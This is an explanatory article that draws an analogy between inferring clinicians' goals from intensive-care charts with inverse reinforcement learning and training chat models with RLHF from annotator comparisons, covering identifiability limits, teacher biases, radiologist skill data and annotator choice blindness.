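# Clinical reward inference as an analogy for learning values from flawed human feedback

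## How do learning from clinicians and learning from annotators correspond?

Clinical reward inference is the attempt to infer clinicians' goals from the treatments recorded in patient charts. It uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a family of methods that infer a reward function from an agent's observed behaviour. A reward function gives situations or actions a numerical score that represents what the agent is trying to achieve. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI models, especially chat models. People called annotators, whom companies often pay by the example, compare or rate the model's outputs. Developers train a second model to predict these judgments, then train the first model further to produce outputs that the second one scores highly.

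Intensive-care doctors and annotators pose much the same problem for a learning system, although their jobs have little in common. Nobody can fully specify good treatment or a good answer, so the system has to infer the objective from the choices of people who are skilled, hurried and sometimes wrong. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) traces RLHF back to revealed preference theory, the part of economics that studies how to learn people's goals from their behaviour. IRL starts from the same idea.

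### A patient with low blood pressure

When an intensive care patient's blood pressure drops, the clinician can give fluid through a vein to increase blood volume, start a vasopressor (a drug that narrows the blood vessels), do both, or wait. Too little treatment starves the organs of oxygen, and excess fluid can collect in the lungs. A few hours later, new readings arrive and the clinician chooses again.

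Reinforcement learning describes this with four terms. The *state* is the patient's condition at one moment, as recorded in the chart by measurements such as blood pressure, heart rate and laboratory results. The *action* is the treatment. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability. For example, part of a policy might be to start a vasopressor with 70% probability when mean blood pressure is below 60. The *reward function* scores states or actions, for example giving a higher score for stable blood pressure and a lower one for fluid in the lungs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, somebody supplies the reward function, and the algorithm searches for the policy that collects the most reward over the whole course of treatment.

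Researchers have to make these terms concrete before a computer can use them. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe each patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by 48 clinical variables in every four-hour interval. They sort the doses of fluid and of vasopressor into five levels each, which gives 25 possible actions. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) use coarser categories. They group readings from 4,488 patients with low blood pressure at a Boston hospital into 200 typical conditions and allow four actions: no treatment, vasopressors, a one-off dose of epinephrine, or vasopressors and epinephrine together.

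Reward functions are hard to write by hand. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes the simplest hand-written one for sepsis, which gives +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies. This reward leaves out secondary aims such as a shorter stay. It also comes only at the end, so the algorithm has little information about which of the many earlier doses affected the outcome. Richer hand-written rewards can have unintended results. For example, a robot rewarded for moving forward may learn to crawl, because crawling is steadier than walking.

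Chat models can be described in the same terms. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025), the state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and each action leads to the next state by appending that token. The language model is the policy. Only the reward is missing, because no rule can score a condolence letter for tact. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), RLHF in practice usually treats a complete response as one action with one score, so there is normally one decision per prompt, whereas an intensive-care stay has many.

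### From charts to a reward function

An algorithm can copy how clinicians act or use IRL to infer why they act that way, a distinction Brown draws in the lecture slides *Inverse RL and Reward Learning from Preferences*. Inferring the reasons is more useful because they carry over to situations that no demonstration covered.

However, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Every policy is optimal if the reward is constant, such as zero everywhere, because no action is then better than any other. And if a reward function explains the clinicians' choices, so does any version of it with all the scores multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same amount.

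Maximum-entropy IRL is the standard way of choosing among the candidates, and the method that Bovenzi and colleagues use on their charts. It comes from Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who tried it on taxi drivers, inferring route preferences from more than 100,000 miles of satellite-positioning traces in Pittsburgh. For the patient with low blood pressure it would run like this, with invented numbers:

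1. Cut each chart into four-hour blocks, and note the state and the action in every block. Estimate from the same charts how often each treatment leads from one state to another.
2. Choose the features that the reward may depend on and count them. Suppose that over twelve blocks the real patients average 9 with adequate pressure and 1 with fluid in the lungs.
3. Give each feature a weight, and let the reward of a whole stay be the weighted sum of its counts. Start with both weights at zero.
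4. Work out how a somewhat random clinician with those weights would treat, and what counts would result. At zero weights this imaginary clinician picks treatments blindly. Say the counts come out at 6 and 3.
5. Shift each weight by a small multiple of the difference between the real count and the imaginary one. With a multiple of 0.1, the weight on adequate pressure rises by 0.1 × (9 − 6) = 0.3 and the weight on lung fluid falls by 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 0.2.
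6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the two sets of counts agree.

In symbols, step 5 is **w** ← **w** + α(**μ**<sub>charts</sub> − **μ**<sub>policy</sub>), where **w** holds the weights, **μ** the average counts and α the small multiple.

Maximum entropy comes in at step 4. Matching the counts does not settle the matter, because many different mixtures of treatment courses share the same averages. Ziebart and colleagues choose the mixture with the greatest entropy, roughly the one that is most spread out and so adds the fewest assumptions beyond the counts. The mathematics then forces a particular shape. The probability of a whole course of treatment τ is proportional to exp(R(τ)), the exponential of its total reward. If two courses differ by 1 in total reward, the better one is e times as likely, or about 2.72 to 1. (That is exact where actions have certain outcomes, as on a road map. Patients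 are less predictable, so the calculation in step 4 also has to average over what the body might do next.)

If the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, then two policies with the same feature counts earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. Ziebart and colleagues can therefore guarantee a policy that does nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, even when the data are not enough to identify that standard. The guarantee covers only matching the clinicians, and it no longer holds if they cared about something the features leave out.

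The inferred reward looks medically sensible, at least in part. Bovenzi and colleagues compare the 25 patient conditions with the highest inferred reward and the 25 with the lowest. Lactate, which builds up when tissues run short of oxygen, averages 1.95 millimoles per litre in the high-reward group and 4.53 in the low-reward group. ALT, an enzyme that leaks from damaged liver cells, averages 121 units per litre against 400. Nobody told the algorithm that high levels of either were a bad sign. The pattern is less clear for blood pressure, and the inferred aim is not simply to raise the pressure. Its average is slightly higher in the low-reward group, 75 against 69, but the standard deviation there is about 41, against 1 in the high-reward group. The low-reward conditions therefore probably include both very high and very low pressures.

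All of this assumes that the clinicians were close to optimal. Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that if the decisions were bad, the method will return a reward function that makes them look reasonable.

### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF in its classic form has three steps, which Lambert illustrates with InstructGPT, the model that OpenAI described in 2022.

The first stage of training is imitation. A language model trained only on internet text continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it on roughly 10,000 examples of good answers until it responds in the right form. This version becomes the reference policy, the starting point that later training stays close to.

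The next step is to train the reward model, a learned function that predicts which output annotators would prefer. The language model writes two or more responses to a prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. InstructGPT's developers used about 33,000 prompts at this stage. The reward model gives each response a score, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the difference in scores into the probability that the annotator prefers response A to response B, σ(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>). Training raises the predicted probability of the choices annotators made. If the scores are 2 and 1, for example, the predicted chance that the annotator picks the first response is 73%. If the annotator does pick it, the penalty (the negative logarithm of the probability) is 0.31 and the scores change little. If the annotator picks the other response, the penalty is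 1.31 and training pulls the scores together much more strongly.

In the third step, the annotators are no longer involved. The language model answers about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely while penalizing departures from the reference policy.

Casper and colleagues explicitly assume that a person's desires are consistent with some reward function, and that their feedback is a function of the person, the example and random noise. These assumptions also describe the clinician in maximum-entropy IRL fairly well if "treatment" replaces "feedback".

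Direct Preference Optimization skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, so the reward is only implicit in the probabilities the model gives to different answers. Sun and van der Schaar count the approaches with and without a separate reward model as forms of IRL, since both infer an underlying objective from what people do. Lambert, whose book is current to November 2026, describes RLHF as now one stage among several. It is used alongside large-scale reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer without an annotator. RLHF is still used for tasks that have no such check, and these are also the tasks that resemble medicine.

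### One assumption about teachers

The number 73% belongs to both procedures, and that is no accident of the examples. Both rest on Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often, with random slips that grow rarer as the stakes rise. For a clinician choosing between treatments A and B it reads:

P(A) = exp(βV<sub>A</sub>) / [exp(βV<sub>A</sub>) + exp(βV<sub>B</sub>)] = σ(β(V<sub>A</sub> − V<sub>B</sub>))

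V is the value of a treatment, the total reward that the clinician can expect to follow from it, and β measures how consistently the clinician chooses the treatment with the higher value. When β is 0, the clinician chooses between two treatments at random, and when β is large, the clinician chooses the better one nearly every time. When β is 1, the clinician chooses the better treatment 73% of the time if the values differ by 1, 88% if they differ by 2, and 95% if they differ by 3.

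The Bradley-Terry model uses the same curve for annotators. When two responses differ in reward by 1, an annotator also picks the better one 73% of the time. The usual formula omits β because the scale of the rewards absorbs it.

If the value gap doubles to 2 and the clinician's consistency, β, halves to 0.5, their product is still 1 and the formula still gives 73%. A careless expert with a lot at stake therefore leaves the same record as a careful one with little at stake. More charts or comparisons will not separate the two cases, because the choices determine only the product of β and the gap. This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that no amount of data can single out one answer among the candidates.

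The failure is often harmless, because doubling every reward doesn't change which treatment is best. It matters when consistency varies between settings and the learner assumes that it doesn't. Suppose clinicians have a β of 1 by day and 0.5 at night, when they are tired, and the true gap in reward between two treatments is always 1. At night they choose the better treatment only 62% of the time. A learner that assumes a β of 1 throughout will conclude that the gap shrinks to 0.5 at night. Tired annotators would distort a reward model in the same way. This is a mild case of a wider problem. As *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mentions in passing, behaviour alone is not enough to determine both what people value and how they choose.

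Lang and colleagues explain that if annotators are Boltzmann-rational with a known β, see everything relevant and compare every possible pair, their choice probabilities determine the total reward of every sequence of events up to a single additive constant, which doesn't affect the best policy. They acknowledge that the assumption of Boltzmann rationality is false in practice, but keep it because they regard it as optimistic and expect real people to cause problems at least as bad as the ones they derive.

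*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a justification for this formula that uses maximum entropy a second time. Suppose we know only that someone's choices fall short of the best available reward by a certain amount on average. The Boltzmann distribution is the most spread-out distribution of choices that fits this description, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. This supports using the formula as a default for an observer who knows nothing else about the person, but it isn't evidence that doctors behave that way.

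The same paper gives a general framework for both cases, which Jeon and colleagues call *reward-rational choice*. To interpret any human behaviour, a learner needs the set of options the person was choosing from and a grounding function, which translates each option into the course of events it stands for. This translation is necessary because the reward function can only score courses of events. The learner then assumes that the person's choice among the options was Boltzmann-rational, and updates its beliefs about the reward accordingly.

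An annotator's comparison is the easy case because the options are the two responses on the screen, and each one stands for itself. A demonstration is also a choice, but we don't see the alternatives, which are everything else the demonstrator might have done. The framework also covers less obvious signals, such as someone switching a robot off. The person could press the button or leave it alone, so pressing it is evidence that stopping had a higher reward than whatever the robot was about to do. Lang and colleagues explicitly describe RLHF as a special case of reward-rational choice and place IRL from demonstrations inside the same framework.

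A weak point in learning from clinicians is that the learner can't see which options they had, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner may get these wrong. For example, if the ward had no vasopressor pump free that night, the chart of a patient who received only fluids would make it look as if the clinician preferred fluids. The options an annotator chose from are at least recorded.

Demonstrations and comparisons are both evidence about the same reward function, so a learner can also combine them by multiplying their probabilities. In the simulated environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were more informative at the start, when the learner knew little, and comparisons were more informative later, for fine adjustment. RLHF happens to follow that order, with imitation first and comparisons second.

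### The correspondences

| | Clinical reward inference | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Clinicians treating patients | Annotators judging outputs |
| What the teacher produces | A series of treatment decisions | A verdict on which response is better |
| What the data contain | Vital signs, laboratory results and doses over time | A prompt, the responses and the annotator's choice |
| Assumed model of the teacher | Boltzmann-rational choice among possible treatments | Bradley-Terry choice between the responses shown |
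| What the system learns | A reward function, and often a treatment policy | A reward model, then a trained language model |
| How to check the result | Old charts: unseen decisions, reweighted outcomes, clinicians' review | Unseen comparisons, and new verdicts on the trained model's outputs |

Few papers set out the whole analogy. The table combines work from both fields, but matching its rows is an interpretation, and neither field has tested the match itself. The formal part of the analogy holds because the equations are the same, but this doesn't establish how much carries over in practice.

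The correspondence in the last row is somewhat imperfect. Developers can show a new chat model's answers to fresh annotators within days. Trying out an untested treatment policy on patients is, as Riachi and colleagues point out, infeasible or even unethical, so researchers estimate its results from past charts. A common technique gives each chart a weight. For every step, it divides the probability of the recorded treatment under the new policy by its probability under the clinicians' policy, then multiplies these ratios together. If the new policy is twice as likely as the clinicians to give the recorded treatment at each of twelve steps, the chart gets a weight of 2<sup>12</sup>, or 4,096. The estimate can therefore depend mostly on a handful of patients. Collecting new verdicts from annotators avoids this problem, but these annotators are the same kind of people, with the same blind spots,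 as those whose verdicts trained the model.

Two recent papers cross from one column to the other, and they are the best evidence that the analogy has some practical content.

Tan and colleagues apply the RLHF method to intensive care. They argue that clinicians often fall short of the near-optimal behavior that IRL assumes, so they learn from comparisons between patients' courses instead of from the treatment choices themselves. They had a language model read the discharge summaries for 25,370 intensive-care stays and grade each course from 1 (death after rapid, potentially modifiable decline) to 5 (survival with a good recovery). Any two stays with different grades make a pair, and a Bradley-Terry model learns a reward for each four-hour step such that the better stay has the higher total. In tests on past records, the resulting policies were associated with more days free of organ support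 and faster recovery from shock, while mortality was about the same as with rewards that use outcomes alone. No clinician compared two patients, since the comparisons came from the language model's grades of summaries that clinicians had written. As a check, three clinicians independently graded 150 of the summaries.

Inferring a reward from demonstrations, as is done with clinicians, can also be used to train chat models. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) does this without any comparisons by annotators. It describes each response by eight features, including its length and its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, and fits a simple classifier to tell demonstrations from the model's own attempts. The reward for a response is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that it is a demonstration. After plain imitation of 4,000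 demonstrations, a small model beat its original version in 79.0% of contests, excluding ties. Further training on the inferred reward raised that to 85.8%, so imitation alone had not captured everything useful in the demonstrations. Although the title refers to imitating humans, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations in the main experiment, and another AI model judged the contests.

If doctors and annotators are the same kind of teacher, then the same questions apply to both. Can a learner tell their mistakes from their aims? What happens when it sees information they did not, or they saw information it does not? How should it interpret their disagreements? What goes wrong when it optimises an imperfect measure of what they want? Should it imitate them or try to surpass them? We also need to ask where the similarity between a doctor's chart and an annotator's comparison ends.

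## Can a learner tell a teacher's mistakes from the teacher's aims?

Random mistakes are easier for a learner to handle. If a doctor occasionally gives the wrong dose, the recorded doses scatter around the intended one, and the errors average out over enough charts. Systematic mistakes don't average out, because they all go in the same direction. A doctor who always gives too much fluid leaves the same record as one who wants patients to have that much, and more charts only make the excess look more deliberate.

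*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a learner cannot tell these two doctors apart from their behaviour alone. Even a learner that knew what a person would do in every possible situation could not work out from this what the person wants.

### Any aim fits any behaviour

The proof splits a person into two hidden parts. The reward function R is what the person wants. The planner p is everything that turns wants into actions, including knowledge, reasoning, habits and biases. Boltzmann rationality, which both clinical reward inference and RLHF assume, is one of many possible planners. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's policy π, so p(R) = π. The learner sees only π and has to recover both p and R.

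For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. To prove this, one can choose the planner that produces the policy whatever reward it receives. A doctor with this planner would treat patients the same way whether the doctor wanted to cure them, bill them or get home early, so the charts can't rule out any reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three explanations of this sort, which they call degenerate. Take a doctor who starts a vasopressor whenever blood pressure falls below 60:

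- The doctor wants nothing (the reward is zero everywhere) and follows the rule by rote.
- The doctor is perfectly rational and wants only to perform these exact actions. Each one earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, whether or not the patient lives.
- The doctor hates performing these actions, which earn −1 each, and is so perverse as to choose the worst option every time.

The trick in the third explanation also works on sensible explanations. If the charts fit a competent doctor who wants patients to live, they also fit a doctor who wants patients to die but always does the opposite of what would achieve that.

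Choosing the wrong explanation can lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show that, for every policy the learner might follow, there is a reward function consistent with the record on which its loss is at least half the largest loss that any policy could have.

Assuming a planner makes the problem harder to see but doesn't solve it. Even if clinicians are Boltzmann-rational, their behaviour determines the reward only up to a "potential", as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains. A potential is roughly a bonus that the person gains on entering a state and loses on leaving it, so it doesn't affect what the person does. If the clinicians are not Boltzmann-rational, the fit won't reveal it. Any policy that gives every action some probability has a maximum-entropy explanation, according to *Inverse Reinforcement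 Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), but the reward in that explanation need not be the person's own.

### Simpler explanations are no help

Scientists usually get out of this kind of trap by preferring simple explanations, and a murderous doctor who gets everything backwards hardly sounds simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes down the planner and the reward. By that measure the murderous doctor does surprisingly well:

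1. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so a program for any explanation that fits is almost a program for the policy. No explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself.
2. A degenerate explanation is the policy plus a line or two of code, such as an instruction to ignore the reward and follow the policy.
3. The degenerate explanations are therefore about as short as an explanation can be.
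4. Turning any explanation into its opposite takes two minus signs, so simplicity cannot separate a reward function from its negative.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a loophole in this argument. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that expresses the true explanation in one character. They exclude such languages as unreasonable, and it is hard to see how anyone could design one without already knowing the true explanation. Simplicity still doesn't identify the true explanation if a program's running time counts as well as its length. Requiring a simple reward doesn't help either, because the doctor who works by rote has the simplest reward possible. Requiring a simple planner fails too, because the doctor who only wants to perform these exact actions has a very simple one.

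Their further claim, that the true explanation is longer than the degenerate ones, is a plausible conjecture but less solid than the rest. They argue that a true account of a person must describe in detail how strongly each bias operates and when. Much of this detail is not in the policy, because people disagree about what counts as a bias, and the same person may change their mind when the question is worded differently. The main conclusion doesn't depend on this claim, because a tie between a reward and its opposite is already a serious problem.

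Yet people constantly judge each other's mistakes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call *normative assumptions*. These are beliefs, not learned from observation, about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One example is "Doctors generally want their patients to live", which rules out the murderous doctor.

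Normative assumptions are easy to overlook because people make them readily. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she is ahead, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that he is ahead. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. Watching how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards can tell us which one she has only if we assume that she plays sensibly once she knows them.

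A learner's assumptions about a person can determine what it infers from their behaviour. In an essay on what goes wrong when IRL uses a false model of the person, Steinhardt and Evans simulate someone who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. Two learners observe the same behaviour. The first assumes that the person is rational apart from random slips, and after six days of waiting it is very confident that the person doesn't care about the task. The second allows that the person may give too much weight to the present, as procrastinators do, and it never becomes confident that the person doesn't care.

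Researchers can also assume that the teacher is improving, which would suit junior doctors. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies teachers who choose poorly at first and improve with experience. It proves that a learner can recover something about the reward under some versions of this assumption, but that no such guarantee is possible under others.

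### A doctor who treats at 13%

The murderous doctor is easy to dismiss, but some cases leave two reasonable explanations. Suppose a doctor gives antibiotics to every patient whose chance of pneumonia exceeds 13% and sends the rest home. Let k be the number of needless treatments that would be as bad as one missed case. For a patient whose chance of pneumonia is p, the expected harm, measured in needless treatments, is 1 − p if the doctor treats and pk if the doctor sends the patient home. Treating is better when pk > 1 − p, or equivalently when p > 1/(1 + k).

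If a doctor's charts show treatment starting at a 13% risk, two explanations fit them equally well. The doctor may judge the risks correctly and think a miss matters 6.71 times as much as a needless treatment, which puts the right threshold at 1/7.71, or 13%. Or the doctor may think the two errors matter equally, which puts the right threshold at 50%, but mistake a true risk of 13% for 50%.

Now let a learner take over. It estimates the risks accurately and pursues whatever aim it has inferred.

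| True chance of pneumonia | The doctor | Learner that infers "misses are worse" | Learner that infers "the doctor overestimates" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Sends home | Sends home | Sends home |
| 20% | Treats | Treats | Sends home |
| 40% | Treats | Treats | Sends home |
| 60% | Treats | Treats | Treats |

The two learners disagree about every patient whose chance of pneumonia is between 13% and 50%. For 100 patients with a 30% chance, treating everyone means 70 needless treatments, and sending everyone home means 30 missed cases. If a miss is 6.71 times as bad as a needless treatment, those 30 misses do as much harm as 201 needless treatments, nearly three times the harm of treating everyone. If the two errors are equally bad, treating everyone does more than twice the harm of sending everyone home.

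These are only two of the possible explanations. Suppose the doctor multiplies the true odds of pneumonia by some factor b. The doctor then treats whenever odds × b × k > 1, and a learner can infer from the charts only that bk = 6.71. The doctor might double the odds and think a missed case is 3.36 times as bad as needless antibiotics. Or the doctor might think needless antibiotics are twice as bad as a missed case (k = 0.5) but panic and multiply the odds by 13.42. A learner that inferred k = 0.5 would treat only patients whose probability of pneumonia is above 67%.

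As with stakes and consistency, we can infer only a product from the choices, not its separate factors, but here the ambiguity changes who gets treated. The list of explanations is still incomplete, because the doctor might know something about these patients that the chart leaves out. Steinhardt and Evans make the same point about someone who takes a drug widely known not to work. The person may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects.

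### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) estimated the figure of 6.71 from data on real doctors. They used 5.5 million chest X-rays ordered by emergency departments in the US veterans' health system between 1999 and 2015. Their main analysis covers about 4.7 million of these cases and 3,199 radiologists.

Radiologists differ in how often they diagnose pneumonia. Moving patients from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise their chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Much of the earlier research assumed that such differences came from preferences, with some doctors more worried than others about missing a case. Chan and colleagues asked how much came from skill, meaning how accurately a radiologist can tell who has pneumonia.

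The researchers had two advantages over someone with only patient charts. First, which radiologist read an X-ray depended mostly on who was available when it came in, so different radiologists at the same hospital and time saw similar patients. The researchers call this quasi-random assignment. Second, they knew which patients were diagnosed later, so they could count a visit as a miss if the patient went home without a diagnosis and received one within ten days.

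Suppose two radiologists are equally skilled but one is more cautious and makes 10 more pneumonia diagnoses per 1,000 similar patients. Between 0 and 10 of those extra patients have pneumonia, so the cautious radiologist should miss that many fewer cases. In the data, however, every 10 extra diagnoses came with about 3 extra misses. The pattern was slightly stronger in the 44 of 104 hospital stations where the researchers found no sign that patients' ages differed between radiologists. Equal skill could explain this only if diagnosing pneumonia and giving antibiotics made people more likely to come back with pneumonia. It is more sensible to conclude that the radiologists who diagnose more are, on average, worse at telling who is ill.

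If missing a case is harmful, it also makes sense for less skilled doctors to diagnose and treat more people, because they can't tell as clearly who is ill. A learner that assumed all doctors were equally skilled would mistake this caution for a stronger dislike of missing cases.

To put numbers on skill and preferences, Chan and colleagues fitted a model in which each radiologist sees a noisy signal of the patient's condition and diagnoses everyone whose signal is above a personal cutoff. The signal's correlation with the true condition averaged 0.85, and ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 0.93 at the 90th. The cost of a miss relative to a needless diagnosis averaged 6.71 and ranged from 5.60 to 7.91, which corresponds to treatment thresholds between about 15% and 11%. So the radiologists wanted much the same thing and differed more in their ability to achieve it.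 Giving them all the same skill would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and the variation in miss rates by 78%. Giving them all the same preferences would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and have no significant effect on misses. (Each figure is the fall in the standard deviation when only one factor changes, so they need not add up to 100%.)

*The role of diagnostic skill*, a summary by the same researchers in Microeconomic Insights, explains that random assignment and the two rates are nearly enough to conclude that a radiologist who both diagnoses more and misses more than a colleague is less skilled. The percentages and the 6.71 also depend on the model's assumptions that signals follow a bell curve, that radiologists choose the best cutoff for their own preferences, and that they know how skilled they are. The follow-up check is informative only for untreated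 patients, because it is often impossible to tell whether a patient who has taken antibiotics had pneumonia. Some patients may also have gone to other hospitals, though the results were similar among those who relied heavily on the veterans' system.

The assumption that radiologists know their own skill matters most here, because it reintroduces the problem of the 13% doctor. In an appendix, Chan and colleagues drop it and show that the data are then not enough to separate a radiologist's preferences from a mistaken belief about their own skill. They then try the opposite assumption, that every radiologist weighs a miss at exactly 6.71, and attribute the remaining differences in cutoffs to mistaken beliefs. On that reading, which the data also fit, the less skilled radiologists tend to overestimate themselves.

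So the return visits let us separate how well a radiologist sees from where the radiologist sets the cutoff, but they don't show why the cutoff is there. An economist who already has a view on how bad a missed case is can evaluate the cutoff without knowing the reason for it, but a learner trying to get that view from the radiologists needs to know the reason.

### Using colleagues as the standard

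Intensive-care charts rarely include random assignment or a clean follow-up test. Bovenzi and colleagues, whose inferred reward for patients with low blood pressure looked medically sensible, try to find mistakes from the charts alone by treating clinicians' consensus as the standard and looking for patients whose treatment departed from it.

They first fit IRL to all the charts. For every decision, they then use the learned reward to calculate the shortfall, which is how much lower the expected reward is for the clinician's action than for the best available action. A patient's score is e raised to the power of minus the average shortfall. If four decisions have shortfalls of 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.3, the average is 0.1 and the score is e<sup>−0.1</sup>, or about 0.90. They rank the patients by score, drop the lower-scoring half and fit IRL again to the rest.

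The conditions with the highest reward hardly change, but those with the lowest reward become more extreme. Average ALT, the liver enzyme, rises from 400 to 813 units per litre, and average lactate rises from 4.53 to 5.30 millimoles per litre. When Bovenzi and colleagues dropped half the patients at random, these two averages changed much less, so the ranking picks out a distinctive group.

The group may be distinctive for some reason other than bad treatment. Suppose that nine in ten doctors mistake a 13% chance of pneumonia for a 50% chance, and the tenth judges it correctly. The first fit will then represent treating at 13% as the doctors' aim. The tenth doctor's decisions will differ most from the consensus, so the method will drop them, and the second fit will reflect the error even more strongly. Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that a poor first fit can cause the method to discard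 good data, and they suggest using several random starting points or pruning more gently. These might help if the first fit is poor by chance, but not if most of the clinicians are wrong.

The evidence of improvement is also circular. Patients with low blood pressure do better under the new policy, but "better" means a higher learned reward. The most striking result, that Black patients with low blood pressure would gain more than White patients from consensus treatment, uses the same measure. Bovenzi and colleagues see this as a sign of unequal care, in line with earlier research. They may well be right, but the result supports their view only if the learned reward tracks what is good for patients, which is still in question.

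The only external check found no significant difference in hospital deaths between patients whose charts the method dropped and those whose charts it kept, either among patients with low blood pressure (p = 0.29) or among those with sepsis (p = 0.51). Bovenzi and colleagues reply that death is a crude measure, that patients start out in different conditions, and that length of stay or a return to normal vital signs might be more informative. These are fair points, but a method for finding bad decisions should eventually predict something other than its own score.

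### Annotators who like long answers

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists several common tendencies among annotators: they see longer answers as more helpful, they prefer fluent answers even when those are wrong, and their standards drift over time. Each raises the same problem as the 13% threshold. An annotator who keeps choosing the longer answer may want the extra detail or may be mistaking length for quality, and the recorded choice is the same either way.

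The Bradley-Terry model treats every consistent tendency in a teacher's choices as part of the teacher's aim. If annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the model scores the longer answer 0.41 higher, because σ(0.41) is about 0.6. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

The textbook's remedies include controlling for length, checking facts and asking experts. Some of these rely on unstated normative assumptions. Controlling for length, for instance, assumes that people don't want length for its own sake, which is reasonable for most questions but probably wrong for someone who asked for a detailed explanation.

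A more direct approach is to ask annotators for their reasons. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how far such reasons can be trusted by adapting a psychology experiment on "choice blindness", the failure to notice that someone has switched your choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some choices, a new page showed the response they had picked and asked them to justify it. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the response they had rejected instead.

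Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. One participant chose an answer that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the rejected answer, which claimed that Lucifer *is* a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Some people seemed to half-notice the swaps. Their justifications matched the response they had originally picked, or they described the switch when a questionnaire later asked about it.

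The 91% is not an error rate for labels, because the swap happened after the choice and a real annotation platform would have recorded the original choice correctly. Part of the effect may also be poor memory for unfamiliar text, since participants could no longer see the two responses side by side. The experiment does show that a confident, specific justification is weak evidence of why someone chose an answer, or even of which answer they chose. Asking annotators for reasons is therefore a poor way to separate their mistakes from their aims.

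In a second experiment, Wu measured how much damage wrong labels do. Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in about 160,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, then trained reward models of two sizes on them. The measure was the reward margin, the average gap in score between the preferred and the rejected response on unseen pairs. The smaller model's margin halved when 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at 33%.

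Accuracy, the measure developers usually watch, fell by less than one percentage point when 10% of the labels were reversed. The Bradley-Terry formula explains why. If annotators prefer an answer 80% of the time and 30% of labels are reversed at random, the labels still favor that answer 62% of the time. The gap in scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49, but the better answer still scores higher. Halving the gap for such a pair takes 22% reversed labels. This is between Wu's two figures, so the reward models behaved much as the formula predicts.

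A smaller margin still does harm because, unless developers rescale the rewards, the penalty for departing from the reference policy counts for relatively more and the language model learns less from the annotators. The smaller reward model also relied more on length. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of them were reversed.

Those labels were wrong at random, which is the easy case. Wu also reversed labels selectively. Reversing the clearest 30% of pairs changed how the smaller model ranked 23% of test pairs, while reversing the closest 30% changed how it ranked 40%. This is worrying because a bias towards longer or more confident answers is most likely to decide the label when a pair is close.

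An annotator's answer may also reflect neither a mistake nor an aim. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators often have no real preference between two responses and produce an answer because the task demands one. It proposes testing for consistency, since there may be little to learn from someone who answers differently each time. This test can detect such answers but not systematic error, because an annotator who always picks the longer response is perfectly consistent.

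### What could play the part of the return visit?

Chan and colleagues say their approach could work elsewhere if cases reach decision-makers more or less at random, the decisions are meant to match some underlying fact, and evidence of that fact emerges after at least one of the possible decisions.

Annotation meets the first condition more easily than medicine does, because a company can assign examples to annotators at random. For some tasks it also meets the other two. Suppose annotators accept or reject computer programs, and someone then runs every program to see whether it works. An annotator who accepts more programs than a colleague but also rejects more of the working ones must be less skilled, for the same reason as with the radiologists. This check is better than the hospitals' because it covers both accepted and rejected programs.

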